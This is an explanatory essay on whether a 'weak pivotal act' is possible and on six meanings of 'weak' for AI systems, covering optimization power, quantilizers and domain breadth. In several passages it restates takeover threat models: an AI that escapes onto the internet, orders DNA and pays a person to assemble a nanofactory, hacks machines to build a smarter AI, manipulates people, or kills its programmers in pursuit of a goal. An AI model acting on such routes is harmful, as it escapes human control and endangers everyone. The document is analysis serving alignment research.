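# What "weak" means in the debate over weak pivotal acts

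## The dispute over weak pivotal acts and six meanings of "weak"

In AI alignment, a pivotal act is a deliberate action that changes the world enough to stop anyone from later building an AI that destroys it. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its builders intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and defined the term "pivotal act", expects the first AI much smarter than people to kill everyone unless its builders have solved that problem. Some people hope to get around the problem with a weak pivotal act, one that someone could carry out with an AI too weak to be dangerous but that people cannot already carry out without AI. Yudkowsky holds that no such act exists. The strength of his case depends on what "weak" means, and the word can refer to at least six different properties of an AI system.

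### Why anyone would want a pivotal act

The case for a pivotal act begins with competition between AI developers. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI competent across the whole range of human intellectual work. He predicts that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which developers train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors, with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power, become able to build AGI that dangerous.

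On this view, a leading lab gains very little by being careful. Even if it aligns its AI perfectly and uses it to cure diseases, the other five labs will still reach the same capability, and one careless lab among them is enough to destroy the world. Yudkowsky thinks that whoever gets the capability first has to use the lead to end the acute risk period, which is the time during which some actor could build an AI that destroys the world and nothing reliably prevents it.

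Yudkowsky said in 2022 that an agreement among the big developers to hold back would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in hardware and software both stopped worldwide. MIRI has since turned toward governments anyway. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* expected policy and communications to take priority over research, and included an international agreement among MIRI's goals. Others reject the pivotal-act framing. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Andrew Critch would rather see many states and companies make the change piece by piece than one lab make it alone. A commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* thinks the idea replaces a messy problem with a tidier but harder one.

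People often use "pivotal act" much more broadly than its definition allows. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, many of them picked up the term from context after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, and never read the definition. Arbital, a wiki on which Yudkowsky set out much of his vocabulary, defines the term in *Pivotal act* as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The long time scale is meant to exclude deeds that help with AI risk only by some roundabout route, as almost any good deed might. Curing cancer does not count, nor does proving the Riemann hypothesis or making a billion dollars on the stock market. *Pivotal act* compares the situation to humanity repeatedly dealing from a deck of cards that contains a few aces, each representing a superintelligence. A card that slows the dealing by one per cent does not meaningfully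 change the game, but a card that stops the dealing, or turns most of the remaining aces from bad to good, does.

Arbital's definition of a pivotal act is broader than the one *AGI Ruin* uses. One of Arbital's examples is an AI that scans fifty human researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them the equivalent of centuries to work on alignment. This counts as pivotal because it changes the odds so much, even though it doesn't stop anyone from building anything. *AGI Ruin* requires the act to prevent other projects from destroying the world. A proposal could meet the broader standard but fail the stricter one, so anyone who proposes a weak pivotal act should say which standard they mean. Yudkowsky's denial concerns the stricter standard, as does this discussion.

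### "Burn all GPUs" as a gauge of power

Yudkowsky usually illustrates how powerful such an act would have to be with the example "burn all GPUs", in which someone uses an AGI to build nanomachines that find and destroy every GPU in the world.

He does not propose doing this. He thinks it would be a needlessly difficult task to align, because the machines would have to handle the complications of the open world. He chose it partly because every act he knows of that would suffice is, he says, outside the Overton window (the range of policies that people can discuss respectably). An example he disowns lets him discuss the required power without defending a plan. He calls it a "mild overestimate" of the power needed, and notes that if it were not an overestimate, it would be the minimal pivotal act and he could no longer deny recommending it.

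He also uses the example to test proposed alignment methods, asking their proponents how they would use them to align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He reports that many proposals fail because either the system could never do anything so large, or it could and the method would not make it safe.

This example has two weaknesses as a measure. Yudkowsky has said elsewhere that he has a different, more alignable act in mind, but he does not name it, so nobody can check how mild the overestimate is. He also uses the example to gauge both the size of the change to the world and the level of machine cognition needed to bring it about, and these need not go together. A president who orders a nuclear strike produces an enormous effect with hardly any thought, because other people have already built the missiles. Yudkowsky has reasons for thinking that a pivotal act's large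 effect does require powerful thinking, but the example itself does not supply them.

### The claim in item 7

The denial of weak pivotal acts is item 7 of *AGI Ruin*. Nobody has managed to name one, Yudkowsky writes, because "nothing like that exists". To qualify, an act would have to meet three conditions:

- The AI used for it is weak enough to be passively safe.
- The act is strong enough to prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later.
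- People cannot just go and do it now, and have to wait for AI.

Without the last condition the claim would be uninteresting, since an act that needs no AI trivially needs no dangerous AI. The condition also makes the claim hard to counter. The people who want to stop the race face opponents of roughly their own ability. If they cannot win now, Yudkowsky reasons, they need a system that can work out things they were nowhere near working out themselves, and he does not believe such a system is harmless. His example of a proposal that is too weak is to set GPT-4 loose on Twitter to supply scientifically literate arguments about everything. He grants that this would be "cool", but argues that it would not stop Facebook AI Research, his stock example of the rival lab, from destroying the world six months later.

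Yudkowsky's list applies "weak" to different things. In item 5 he writes of "a very weak system", in item 7 the weak thing is what someone does with the system, and in item 11 "this weak" describes an act within reach of machinery that cannot generalize far beyond its training. MIRI's later edited version of the essay changes "pivotal weak act" in item 7 to "pivotal weak use", which shifts the adjective toward how people use the system. These may all be ways of describing one idea, but readers do get confused. A participant in *Is this a weak pivotal act*, a LessWrong discussion of nanobots that would eat hostile AGIs, could not tell whether the idea failed to be weak because it was too active, because it was illegal, or because even an aligned superintelligence could not do it accurately. The participant settled on "safe due to its weakness" as the defining feature. That seems right as a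 reading of item 7, but it doesn't specify what has to be weak.

### Passive safety, and the sponge

A system is passively safe if it lacks something it would need to cause catastrophe, even if its goals are wrong, so its safety doesn't depend on anyone maintaining safeguards. Yudkowsky writes that if all you need is an object that does nothing dangerous, you could try a sponge, which is very passively safe. Nobody has to inspect a sponge's intentions or guard it, but it also can't stop the next lab from causing a catastrophe. He has called this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. Arbital gives Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it as similar examples.

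He puts the nuclear reactor core at the other end, because it could melt down and stays safe only while people actively maintain the design properties that prevent this. In his view, an AGI carrying out a pivotal act would be similar, even if its builders had succeeded. It would be able to kill everybody and would refrain because of how they designed it. Such a system might be safe, but it would not be *passively* safe, so it would not make the act weak.

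Yudkowsky sets a low bar for "safe". He says he would accept a powerful AGI that performs some pivotal feat of engineering with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. So when he says that no passively safe system could perform such a feat, he is talking about the danger of more or less everyone dying, not about small accidents or rude answers.

Yudkowsky marks the end of passive safety with a list of cases rather than a single level of intelligence, and most of the cases pair an ability with some form of access. One system is smart enough to build nanomachines and has its operators' authorization to do so. Another has no authorization, but can get onto the internet anyway and pay a person to mix the ingredients. A third can hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself on them. A fourth can manipulate people as if they were machinery, and needs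 only a two-way channel to them. Elsewhere in the essay, he adds that a general intelligence much smarter than people is probably a threat even if all it can do is produce text for people to look at. On his account, then, access matters less as ability grows, but below that extreme the same ability may or may not be dangerous depending on the system's access, so "too weak to be dangerous" already seems to describe more than one property.

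### Six ways to be weak

The properties first appear separately in a September 2021 written dialogue between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, moderated by Nate Soares of MIRI. Ngo argued that AIs could become far better than people at understanding the world and at research, including alignment research, before they became power-seeking. Yudkowsky argued that the deep problem-solving ability needed for a pivotal act lies very close to the ability to take over the world, so the first systems capable of a pivotal act will by default be capable of a takeover too.

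Ngo had several kinds of weak system in mind. One understands mathematics better than any human and perhaps understands nothing else. Another knows more than people do but is much less "agentic". A third is an agent that does good experimental work for hours or days but forgets what it is doing after a week or a month. He also asked about a system that writes plans for humans to carry out. Each of these is strong in most respects but lacks something in particular.

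Yudkowsky thought it plausible that a superhuman theorem-prover could be built without agency, and he considered a limit on the system's attention window a sensible precaution, though not a sufficient one. He was much less impressed by the planner that only writes plans, since one further command would turn it into a system that acts on them. He repeatedly asked what we would do with the intelligence once we had weakened it. He said that if a machine-checkable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would switch to that line of research at once, but he knew of no such theorem.

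Yudkowsky objected to the acts Ngo suggested on grounds that match different conditions of what later became item 7. One act was to monitor every AGI project closely enough that the United States and China could work together without each fearing that the other was secretly racing. Yudkowsky replied that countries would not accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that the AI contributed so little to the plan that people could try it already. Another was to present world leaders with arguments or demonstrations compelling enough to make them slow AI development. Yudkowsky objected that this was unsafe because persuasion that strong amounts to superhuman manipulation, which he considers about the worst domain in which to try to align anything. Ngo said that his views on pivotal acts were not very specific and that he was quite uncertain about the geopolitics. They did not resolve the disagreement,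 much of which was about politics rather than how minds work.

Still, the exchange lets us distinguish the kinds of weakness. The table defines each one and names an everyday or well-known system that has little of it.

| Dimension | What it measures | A system low on it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The range and difficulty of results a system can produce when someone directs it at them | A thermostat, which can switch the heating on and off |
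| Optimization power | How strongly a process selects rare, high-scoring outcomes from the possible ones, measurable in bits | A program that draws two designs at random and keeps the better one (about one bit) |
| Domain breadth | How many different subjects and kinds of task a system is competent in, or can learn | AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structures of proteins |
| Agency | The degree to which a system chooses its outputs in order to bring about outcomes it pursues | A weather model, which computes the same forecast whatever anyone does with it |
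| Planning horizon | How far ahead a system plans, values consequences or stays coherent | A car's automatic emergency brake, which looks a few seconds ahead |
| Autonomy | How much a system does without human approval of its steps | A coding assistant that proposes each edit and waits for a programmer to accept it |

Unlike the other meanings of "weak", autonomy depends on how a system is deployed as well as on the system itself. The same coding assistant may wait for approval in one company and run unattended overnight in another.

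Most of these systems are weak in more than one respect, but none has to be weak in all six. AlphaFold 2 is narrow and pursues no outcomes, yet it is extremely good at its one subject. The emergency brake can do only one thing and looks only seconds ahead, yet it acts without the driver's permission. Nobody disputes that modest machines can combine weakness and strength in this way, but Yudkowsky doubts that machines strong enough to end the acute risk period can. Two questions about those machines need an answer: which of the six dimensions safety depends on, and whether Yudkowsky treats the six as one when he argues that nothing weak enough to be safe could be strong enough to matter.

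## Capability and optimization power

People use the word "powerful" for both capability and optimization power, so the two are easy to mix up. Capability is the set of results a system can produce, while optimization power is a measure of how rare a result a process picks out. Neither is quite the same as search effort, which is the number of possibilities a system generates and compares before it settles on one.

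An image classifier can be very capable at its task while exerting little optimization power. It may be better than most people at telling dog breeds apart. Engineers train it by trial and error on millions of labelled photographs, but once trained, it labels each new picture by running a fixed series of calculations, without trying out one answer after another.

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a biological version of this in their 2021 dialogue. Ngo described the visual cortex as recognizing patterns rather than searching for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but pointed out that an animal is more than a visual cortex, and the rest of a cat has to find movements that end with it catching the mouse. He thought much of that search may also have happened in the past, because a cat that misses a mouse gets small adjustments all over its brain and looks up the adjusted patterns next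 time.

Someone trying to make an AI safe by making it weak might remove its ability to search at runtime. This may leave most of its ability in place, because training has already done the searching.

### Dangerous skills and the channels they need

*AGI Ruin* comes closest to specifying dangerous capability in item 3, which lists the cases Yudkowsky uses to mark the end of passive safety. In MIRI's edition, each of the five cases begins with "something smart enough to", which makes them sound like points on a single scale of intelligence. They seem less like points on one scale when the skill is considered separately from the means of using it.

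| Case | What the system is good at | How it reaches the world |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Building a nanosystem | Its operators have explicitly authorized it to build one |
| (b) | Building a nanosystem and getting around limits on its access | Unauthorized internet access, and a person it pays to put the ingredients together |
| (c) | Hacking, and building an AI smarter than itself | Unauthorized internet access, and the machines it hacks |
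| (d) | Treating people as machinery it can manipulate | Any two-way channel to people, authorized or not |
| (e) | Improving itself until it can do (b) or (d) | Its own workings at first, then whatever (b) or (d) requires |

An AI that could design nanomachines, but had no authorization and no ability to get around restrictions, would not fit any of these cases. It would fit (a) if its operators gave it permission and a laboratory, even though it would be no smarter than before. A program could be far above the threshold for (c) or (d) and far below the threshold for the other, because (d) requires no chemistry and (c) requires no insight into people. In case (e), skill at improving AI is dangerous only because of the other skills it leads to. Yudkowsky leaves (a) out of what self-improvement might lead to, presumably because (a) depends on permission, which a system doesn't get just by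 becoming smarter.

The list ends in "etcetera", so even by Yudkowsky's account, showing that a system lacks all five competences would not be enough to show that it is passively safe.

In the dialogue he also compared subjects by how dangerous it is to have a powerful mind think about them. He hoped that people could survive by running a superintelligence only to engineer nanosystems, which he considered lethally dangerous but less so than having it write AI code or model human psychology in great detail. His reason was that solving some subjects puts dangerous strategies within easy reach. This again suggests that a system's overall level of capability is too coarse a measure, and that one has to specify what the system is capable of.

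In item 2 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claims that a system with high enough cognitive powers could bootstrap to overpowering technology from any "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence". In his example, an AI gets onto the internet and emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone, who has no idea that an AI is involved, to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a crude nanofactory, which builds more advanced machinery. This plan depends on access as well as skill, because the AI has to design the molecules but also needs an email account, money, a company willing to fill the order and a person willing to do the mixing. A company that screened its orders could block this particular plan. But Yudkowsky offers the story as a lower bound on what such a mind could do, and expects a smarter planner to find something better.

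Item 10 compresses all this into the phrase "intelligence*capability", where the asterisk means multiplication. Yudkowsky says there that training on the outputs of an unaligned system is safe only if the system operates at a low enough level of this product. "Capability" here seems to mean the means of acting on the world, which is narrower than its usual sense. Treating the two as factors makes some sense, because a highly intelligent system does no harm if it has no outputs, and the same is true of a dull system with access to everything, unless that includes a finished weapon it could set off. Builders can lower the product by reducing either factor.

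The multiplication is only shorthand, though, because neither intelligence nor access is a single general quantity. Skill at designing proteins is useful with access to a protein company but does very little with access to a stock exchange. Each case in item 3 is better described as a particular skill paired with a particular channel of access.

Yudkowsky warns that a mind much smarter than people is probably a threat through text alone. If he is right, the second factor is nearly irrelevant for the most capable systems. He thinks the danger is especially likely with a system trained on terabytes of internet text, as opposed to one whose builders have somehow kept it ignorant of where its code and training came from. So a system's knowledge of people and of its own situation matters, as well as its intelligence and access.

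If he is right, restricting access can make a much-smarter-than-human system passively safe only if nobody ever reads its output, which would make it useless. Restricting access could work for less capable systems. But a pivotal act requires someone to restore that access eventually, either to the system or to people who act on its advice, and the system is then usually no longer weak in this sense.

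### Measuring optimization power in bits

Optimization power has a mathematical definition, which capability lacks. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts from two ingredients. One is a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. The other is a measure over outcomes, which in the simplest case just counts them. To score an outcome, one finds the share of all outcomes that are at least as good, and takes the logarithm:

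optimization power in bits = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

Suppose a process reaches an outcome, and only one in 1,048,576 possible outcomes is at least as good. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, the process has exerted 20 bits of optimization power. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are good enough. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives a smaller example, in which a process reaches the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the score is 2 bits. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the numbers quickly become unwieldy. Producing a play as good as Shakespeare's by randomly shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion attempts, and a trillion is only about 40 bits.

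The score depends heavily on the baseline. A thief who opens a six-digit combination lock has hit a one-in-a-million target, or just under 20 bits, if the baseline is a random code, but has achieved nothing unusual if the baseline is what the owner would have done. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes this choice explicit by including a default distribution, which can represent what one expects to happen if nobody acts. Yudkowsky noticed a version of the problem in how people judge machines. People give a machine little credit for finding a solution that is obvious to them, because it does not seem improbable, even if a chimpanzee would never have found it.

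The preference ordering can be just as hard to pin down. If someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking string, anyone can afterwards invent a mind that wanted exactly that string and credit it with 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky's remedy is to posit a mind and its wants only if doing so shortens the total description of what happens, including the description of the mind. He still thought nobody could calculate an exact figure for the vast majority of real problems, and he offered the measure as a standard to aim at.

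The measure also leaves out effort. Readers of the 2008 post objected that it ignores the number of trials. One imagined two landscapes of equal size, one with a single hill and the other with many, in which the highest points are equally rare. Climbing the single hill is easy and finding the highest of many peaks is hard, yet both get the same score. Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't trying to describe how hard a problem is for a particular way of searching, because a problem that is easy for one mind may be hard for another. A much later commenter distinguished power, which observers can see in the results, from effort, which depends on how the searcher works inside.

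Another early objection was that wealth also lets people achieve unlikely goals, so a high score doesn't necessarily indicate intelligence. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as *efficient* optimization across many domains, and said he did not equate it with a raw number of bits in one domain. But the objection is useful here because bits scored on real-world outcomes combine the thinking and the resources behind a result, the two factors that item 10 multiplies.

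If the baseline is the AI race continuing as it is, a pivotal act takes a lot of optimization, because a world in which nobody can build a catastrophic AI a year from now is a small target. But an AI doesn't necessarily have to supply all of that optimization. In his post, Yudkowsky imagines an extreme case in which the position of a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to the right position takes one bit of optimization. Like the president who orders a nuclear strike, whoever forces the switch has an enormous effect with almost no optimization, because the switch already exists.

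Yudkowsky denies that anyone has such a switch for AI, so he thinks the missing bits would have to come from a machine. His denial is a claim about the present world and the people in it, and being able to express it mathematically is not evidence that it is true.

### The outcome pump

If optimization power is measured by results, something could have a great deal of it without thinking. Yudkowsky has illustrated this with a hypothetical time machine since the early 2000s, when he wrote a story about a device called an Outcome Pump.

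He told Ngo about an earlier, unpublished story in which time travel has to be globally consistent. Everything that happens between the start and end of the time loop must lead to the traveller going back and starting that same loop. This constrains events so tightly that the traveller must have just the experiences that will put him in the right state of mind to take the right actions. In the story, the loop kills the people who built the time machine, although no one decides to kill them. If they had lived, they would not have let the traveller go back, or would not have kept the loop open for so long, so they die in every consistent history.

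Yudkowsky said that this third example of strong optimization, after human intelligence and biological evolution, made him understand the general idea. He later asked people to imagine a paperclip maximizer, the standard example of an AI with a worthless goal, as a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs lead to more paperclips. He hoped they would then stop picturing a character who might be foolish or kind. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and a device that reliably finds outputs that lead to more paperclips will come across it whether or not it has anything like a mind. He took this to mean that the danger comes from the plan, not the planner's psychology, which is a claim about agency.

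The thought experiment shows that optimization power can kill without thought, so "it doesn't really think" is no guarantee of safety. It is less useful for judging how much optimization is dangerous, because the time machine has no limits and makes no mistakes. Yudkowsky grants that it would be far more powerful than any superintelligence, since it could in effect buy winning tickets in a truly random lottery. He claims only that a superintelligence would get paperclips at least as well as any method people can think of. A weak AI, by definition, might miss strategies that people can see. Real optimizers also have to rely on a model of the world that may be wrong, while the time machine works on the world itself.

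### Selection and control

This difference between a model and the world is central to *Selection vs Control* (2019), by the alignment researcher Abram Demski. Demski argues that people should distinguish between two things they call an "optimizer".

Selection chooses among options that it can generate and test. Demski's example is simulated annealing, a standard algorithm that repeatedly constructs a candidate and gets feedback on how good it is, then outputs one final answer. The candidates it discards use only computing time. Control has to get things right as it goes. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which senses where its target is and adjusts its course. Each adjustment changes which later ones are available, and the missile can't go back and try another path.

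Measuring optimization power in bits works much better for selection than for control. A search algorithm has an explicit set of options and an explicit scoring rule, so one can compare its answer with a random pick. A guided missile flies only one path, so saying it hit a small target means comparing that path with flights that never happened. Someone has to decide which flights to count and what an unguided missile would have done. The missile may also contain no explicit scoring rule.

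Some controllers do very well without any search. A plant has no explicit target, but it achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings, and Demski sees it as something like a very elaborate thermostat. A chess program is a controller when it plays a real game, since its moves affect the game, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible continuations. According to Demski, the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it. The search can only be as good as the program's model of its surroundings. If the model is wrong, the program may choose very well among options that exist only in the model and still achieve nothing.

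Search also helps to build controllers. An engineer can train a network in a physics simulator to steer a robot, and the finished network may steer without searching. So a ban on search at run time would not rule out a strong controller. Demski thinks a system that optimizes powerfully without internal search might be severely misaligned, although it would not plan a betrayal in advance as a searching system could. He presents the distinction as a rough cluster of features rather than a formal definition, and says he is still somewhat confused about it.

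Burning all the GPUs in the world would be a control problem. Item 11 of MIRI's edition of *AGI Ruin* points out that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at it, because people would notice. Training works by selection and depends on failures that do little harm. A theorem-prover that checks billions of candidate proofs can be an extremely strong selector and hardly a controller at all, which is one reason to think it safer than its raw optimization power would suggest. This also limits its use. To stop the AI race with a strong selector, someone would need to find a problem that it can attempt repeatedly in private and whose answer people can carry out safely in public on the first try.

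### Quantilizers, or optimizing only so hard

Some researchers have tried to limit the optimization itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, gives a reason to do this. A goal that someone can write down is usually a proxy for what they want, and a proxy that works well under weak optimization may fail in new ways under strong optimization.

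In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer. It uses a base distribution that assigns a probability to every action the system could take. This could, for example, be the probability that a person would take that action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by how well they score on the stated goal, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the probability, and picks among them at random in proportion to their original probabilities. If the base distribution models a person, *q* = 0.1 means picking from the top tenth of what that person might do, as scored by the goal. With *q* = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As *q* shrinks toward zero, it becomes an ordinary maximizer restricted to actions that have nonzero probability in the base distribution.

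The safety guarantee comes from one line of arithmetic. Keeping only a fraction *q* of the probability means dividing what remains by *q*, so that it adds up to one again. If *D(a)* is the base probability of an action and *Q(a)* is the probability that the quantilizer takes it, then

*Q(a)* ≤ *D(a)* / *q*

A *q*-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. This holds even for actions the designers never realized were harmful, so expected harm can't grow by more than the same factor, provided that harm is never negative. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, puts the limit at 10 times the base distribution's expected harm for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. Taylor also answered an old objection to AIs that aim for "good enough", which is that such an AI could get a good-enough result by building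 a ruthless maximizer. If handing the job to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution, it remains fairly unlikely for a quantilizer.

The guarantee can also be stated in bits. Choosing from the top 2⁻¹⁰ of the base distribution exerts at least 10 bits of optimization relative to that baseline and doubles the limit on risk 10 times, once for each of those 10 bits.

Suppose that the base distribution gives some world-saving plan a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, and that the designers set *q* to 2⁻¹⁰. The quantilizer will then choose the plan with a probability of at most 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion. To have a good chance of getting the plan, the designers would need to lower *q* to around 2⁻⁴⁰, but any other action could then also become up to 2⁴⁰ times likelier. If catastrophic actions had a combined probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ under the base distribution, the guarantee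 at *q* = 2⁻¹⁰ would limit their probability to at most 2⁻⁴⁰. At *q* = 2⁻⁴⁰, the limit would be 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand. If they were as likely as the world-saving plan under the base distribution, the limit would be 1.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The example shows that the size of *q* matters less than whether the base distribution, human or otherwise, makes a plan that saves the world much more likely than one that wrecks it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe would easily meet Yudkowsky's standard, since he would accept almost fifty per cent. But a pivotal act only counts as weak if people can't already do it, which pushes the plan's probability under a human base distribution toward zero. If that probability is exactly zero, no quantilizer will choose the plan.

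The guarantee also rests on assumptions about the base distribution and the kind of harm, which *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out in restating Taylor's theorems. The demonstrations behind the base distribution must lose, on average, no more than some amount *k* from effects the stated goal leaves out. A quantilizer then loses at most *k*/*q*, provided these effects can only be harmful. If they can bring unlimited benefits as well as unlimited losses, only pure imitation still has a guarantee. Enormous hidden benefits from a few demonstrated actions could then cancel enormous hidden losses from others, so the demonstrations would look fine on average, but the quantilizer might pick out exactly the harmful actions. The assumption that the omitted effects can only be harmful is weakest for pivotal acts, because an action that changes the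 course of history could plausibly go either way.

Ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI's summary. If a system makes ten separate choices, each from the top tenth, a particular sequence of ten actions can become ten billion times more likely than under the base distribution. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this, but it requires a base distribution over whole plans.

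Carey also tried the idea on three simple computer games, giving each system a flawed goal. In one, a simulated one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward instead of moving forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximize its score, did well on the flawed goal and badly on the real one in all three games, and the quantilizers beat it every time. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of human players in the robot game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only one for which the theory offered a guarantee. These experiments are small, and *q* = 0.01 amounts to fewer than 7 bits. In a comment on a newsletter by Forethought, a research organisation, a proponent of another design for cautious AI says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

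Limiting how hard a system optimizes resembles limiting how many bits it may output. A list of 2ⁿ plans drawn at random from the base distribution will contain, on average, one plan from the top 2⁻ⁿ of that distribution. An unlimited optimizer that may output only the number of a plan on the list, which takes *n* bits, can therefore do about as well as a quantilizer with *q* = 2⁻ⁿ. A system that may output only a few bits is safe for much the same reason as one that optimizes only gently, and it has the same trouble reaching a one-in-a-trillion plan.

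### Turning up the dial

In the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky expected that the optimization power of any dangerous AI would be adjustable, not fixed by its designers. When Ngo asked what he meant by "cranking up" an AGI, he answered that he meant running it "with larger bounds on the for loops, over more GPUs". A for loop is a piece of code that repeats a step a set number of times, and a larger bound means more repetitions. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, plans by searching ahead, and its operators can let it search further. Yudkowsky contrasted it with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, which nobody could run at a greater search depth in the same way. He thought AGI would probably not look exactly like GPT-3, partly because he expected the system that kills everyone to be one that becomes more dangerous when someone turns up a setting of this kind.

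Developers and users can now also vary how much computation a language model uses at run time. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers, so it can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again, and developers let users choose how much of this it does. Another method is to run the same model many times and combine the results. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that its experimental model R1-Zero averaged 71.0 per cent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. When the company had the model answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose to 86.7 per cent. The model was the same in both cases, and only the amount of computation at run time differed. However, the exam has only 30 questions, and mathematics with short, definite answers suits this method unusually well.

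Yudkowsky was right about the dial, though the systems that have it are much more closely related to GPT-3 than he expected. He had said in the same conversation that he might be surprised by what this line of models could do.

More computation helps most where answers are easy to check. Suppose that a model solves a certain problem once in a thousand attempts, and that a checker recognizes a correct solution. A thousand attempts then succeed about 63 per cent of the time, and 4,600 succeed about 99 per cent of the time. Keeping the best of *N* attempts adds roughly log₂ *N* bits of optimization power, so each doubling of the computation adds about one more bit. This is inefficient for very rare plans, since a one-in-a-trillion plan would take about a trillion attempts. Reasoning models can do better than blind repetition, because they use the results of one attempt in the next.

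Repeated sampling has a safety bound like the quantilizer's. An output can be chosen only if it appears among the *N* attempts, so choosing the best of *N* can't make any output more than *N* times as likely as it is in a single attempt. If a model's ordinary outputs are very safe, the best of a modest number of attempts will still be fairly safe. No such simple bound covers a long chain of reasoning, in which each step builds on the last.

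If the same model can be weak with little computation and strong with more, "weak" has to describe the model together with a limit on computation and the tools and checkers people attach to it. Testers can't infer much about how a model will perform with a lot of computation from tests that use little, unless they know how performance grows in between. Anyone who obtains a copy of the model can also set their own limit.

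The limit on attention that Yudkowsky discussed with Ngo was a dial of this sort, which operators would raise slowly and only as far as the task required. Such limits, including a cap on computation, don't make a system passively safe, because they protect people only while someone enforces them. A model with a dial would be passively safe only if it remained harmless at every setting anyone could run it at. Some models may meet that condition, because repeated attempts don't help when a model has no chance of solving a problem or when there is no way to tell a good answer from a bad one. But the model's builders would need evidence about the most it could do, and a test at the usual setting shows only what it does at that setting.

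## Breadth of domain

Another way to weaken an AI is to restrict the subjects it understands. A system with extensive knowledge of molecules but no knowledge that people exist can't bribe or deceive anyone, however much computation it uses. If the same system could do the hard part of a pivotal act, the act might be weak because of this gap in the system's knowledge.

### Three kinds of narrowness

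People may call a system narrow because it learned from data on few subjects, is competent at few tasks, or can't learn new subjects. AlphaFold 2 is narrow in all three ways. It learned from protein sequences and structures, it predicts structures, and it can't learn anything else. But a spam filter may learn from emails on every subject and still only be able to sort emails, while a newborn baby can learn almost anything, though it isn't yet competent at most tasks.

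A general training method can produce a narrow system. DeepMind used its AlphaZero method to train networks to play chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, but it trained a separate network for each game. The chess network can't play Go, whereas a human chess player can learn to.

In the 2021 dialogue, Ngo asked Yudkowsky where he drew the line between AIs that play chess at a human level and AIs that could colonize galaxies. Yudkowsky replied that there was no very simple answer, but that one aspect was "domain generality", which comes from "novel domain learning". Humans can learn this way. Evolution never trained them to breathe underwater or fly into space, but they worked out how to do both.

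Breadth matters for safety because most of the dangerous plans in *AGI Ruin* require knowledge of several subjects. Getting a stranger to mix proteins in a beaker, for example, takes biochemistry and some skill with people. A system that lacks either can't carry out the plan today, but it may be able to next month if it can learn new subjects by itself. So narrow competence makes a system passively safe only if the system also can't learn what it lacks.

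Narrow training doesn't guarantee narrow competence either. Yudkowsky sketched a story, parts of which he marked as guesswork, in which natural selection first favored human ancestors who were good at things like chipping handaxes, and then those who could outwit one another. Outwitting people requires a model of them, and our ancestors could use the same ability to model themselves, which made them reflective and helped their intelligence generalize. They lived on the same savannah throughout, and the selection criterion was always reproduction. Selection never favored the ability to build nuclear reactors, but the genes that helped our ancestors chip flint and scheme were also good enough for that.

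But this happened in only one lineage. Bats, beavers and octopuses also evolved under constant pressure to reproduce, and none of them developed the general ability that lets humans build reactors. The human case shows that training on a narrow set of problems can produce a general learner, but not that it usually does.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky's best-known argument against narrow AI is about paint. If someone trains a system until it drives red cars very well, it will also be able to drive blue ones, even if it has never seen one, because the two tasks have nearly everything in common. He thinks people who ask for an AI that does X but not Y often make this mistake without noticing, because they don't know what X and Y share. (His wider claim, that deep problem-solving patterns link every kind of strength, is a separate matter.)

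He has made a stronger and a weaker version of this argument. Item 8 in MIRI's edition of *AGI Ruin* flatly denies that anyone can build a system that drives only red cars. In the dialogue, he said that one could certainly build, in principle, a red-car driver that can't drive blue cars at all. He claimed only that the first one found by gradient descent would probably drive blue cars too. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the network to reduce its errors.

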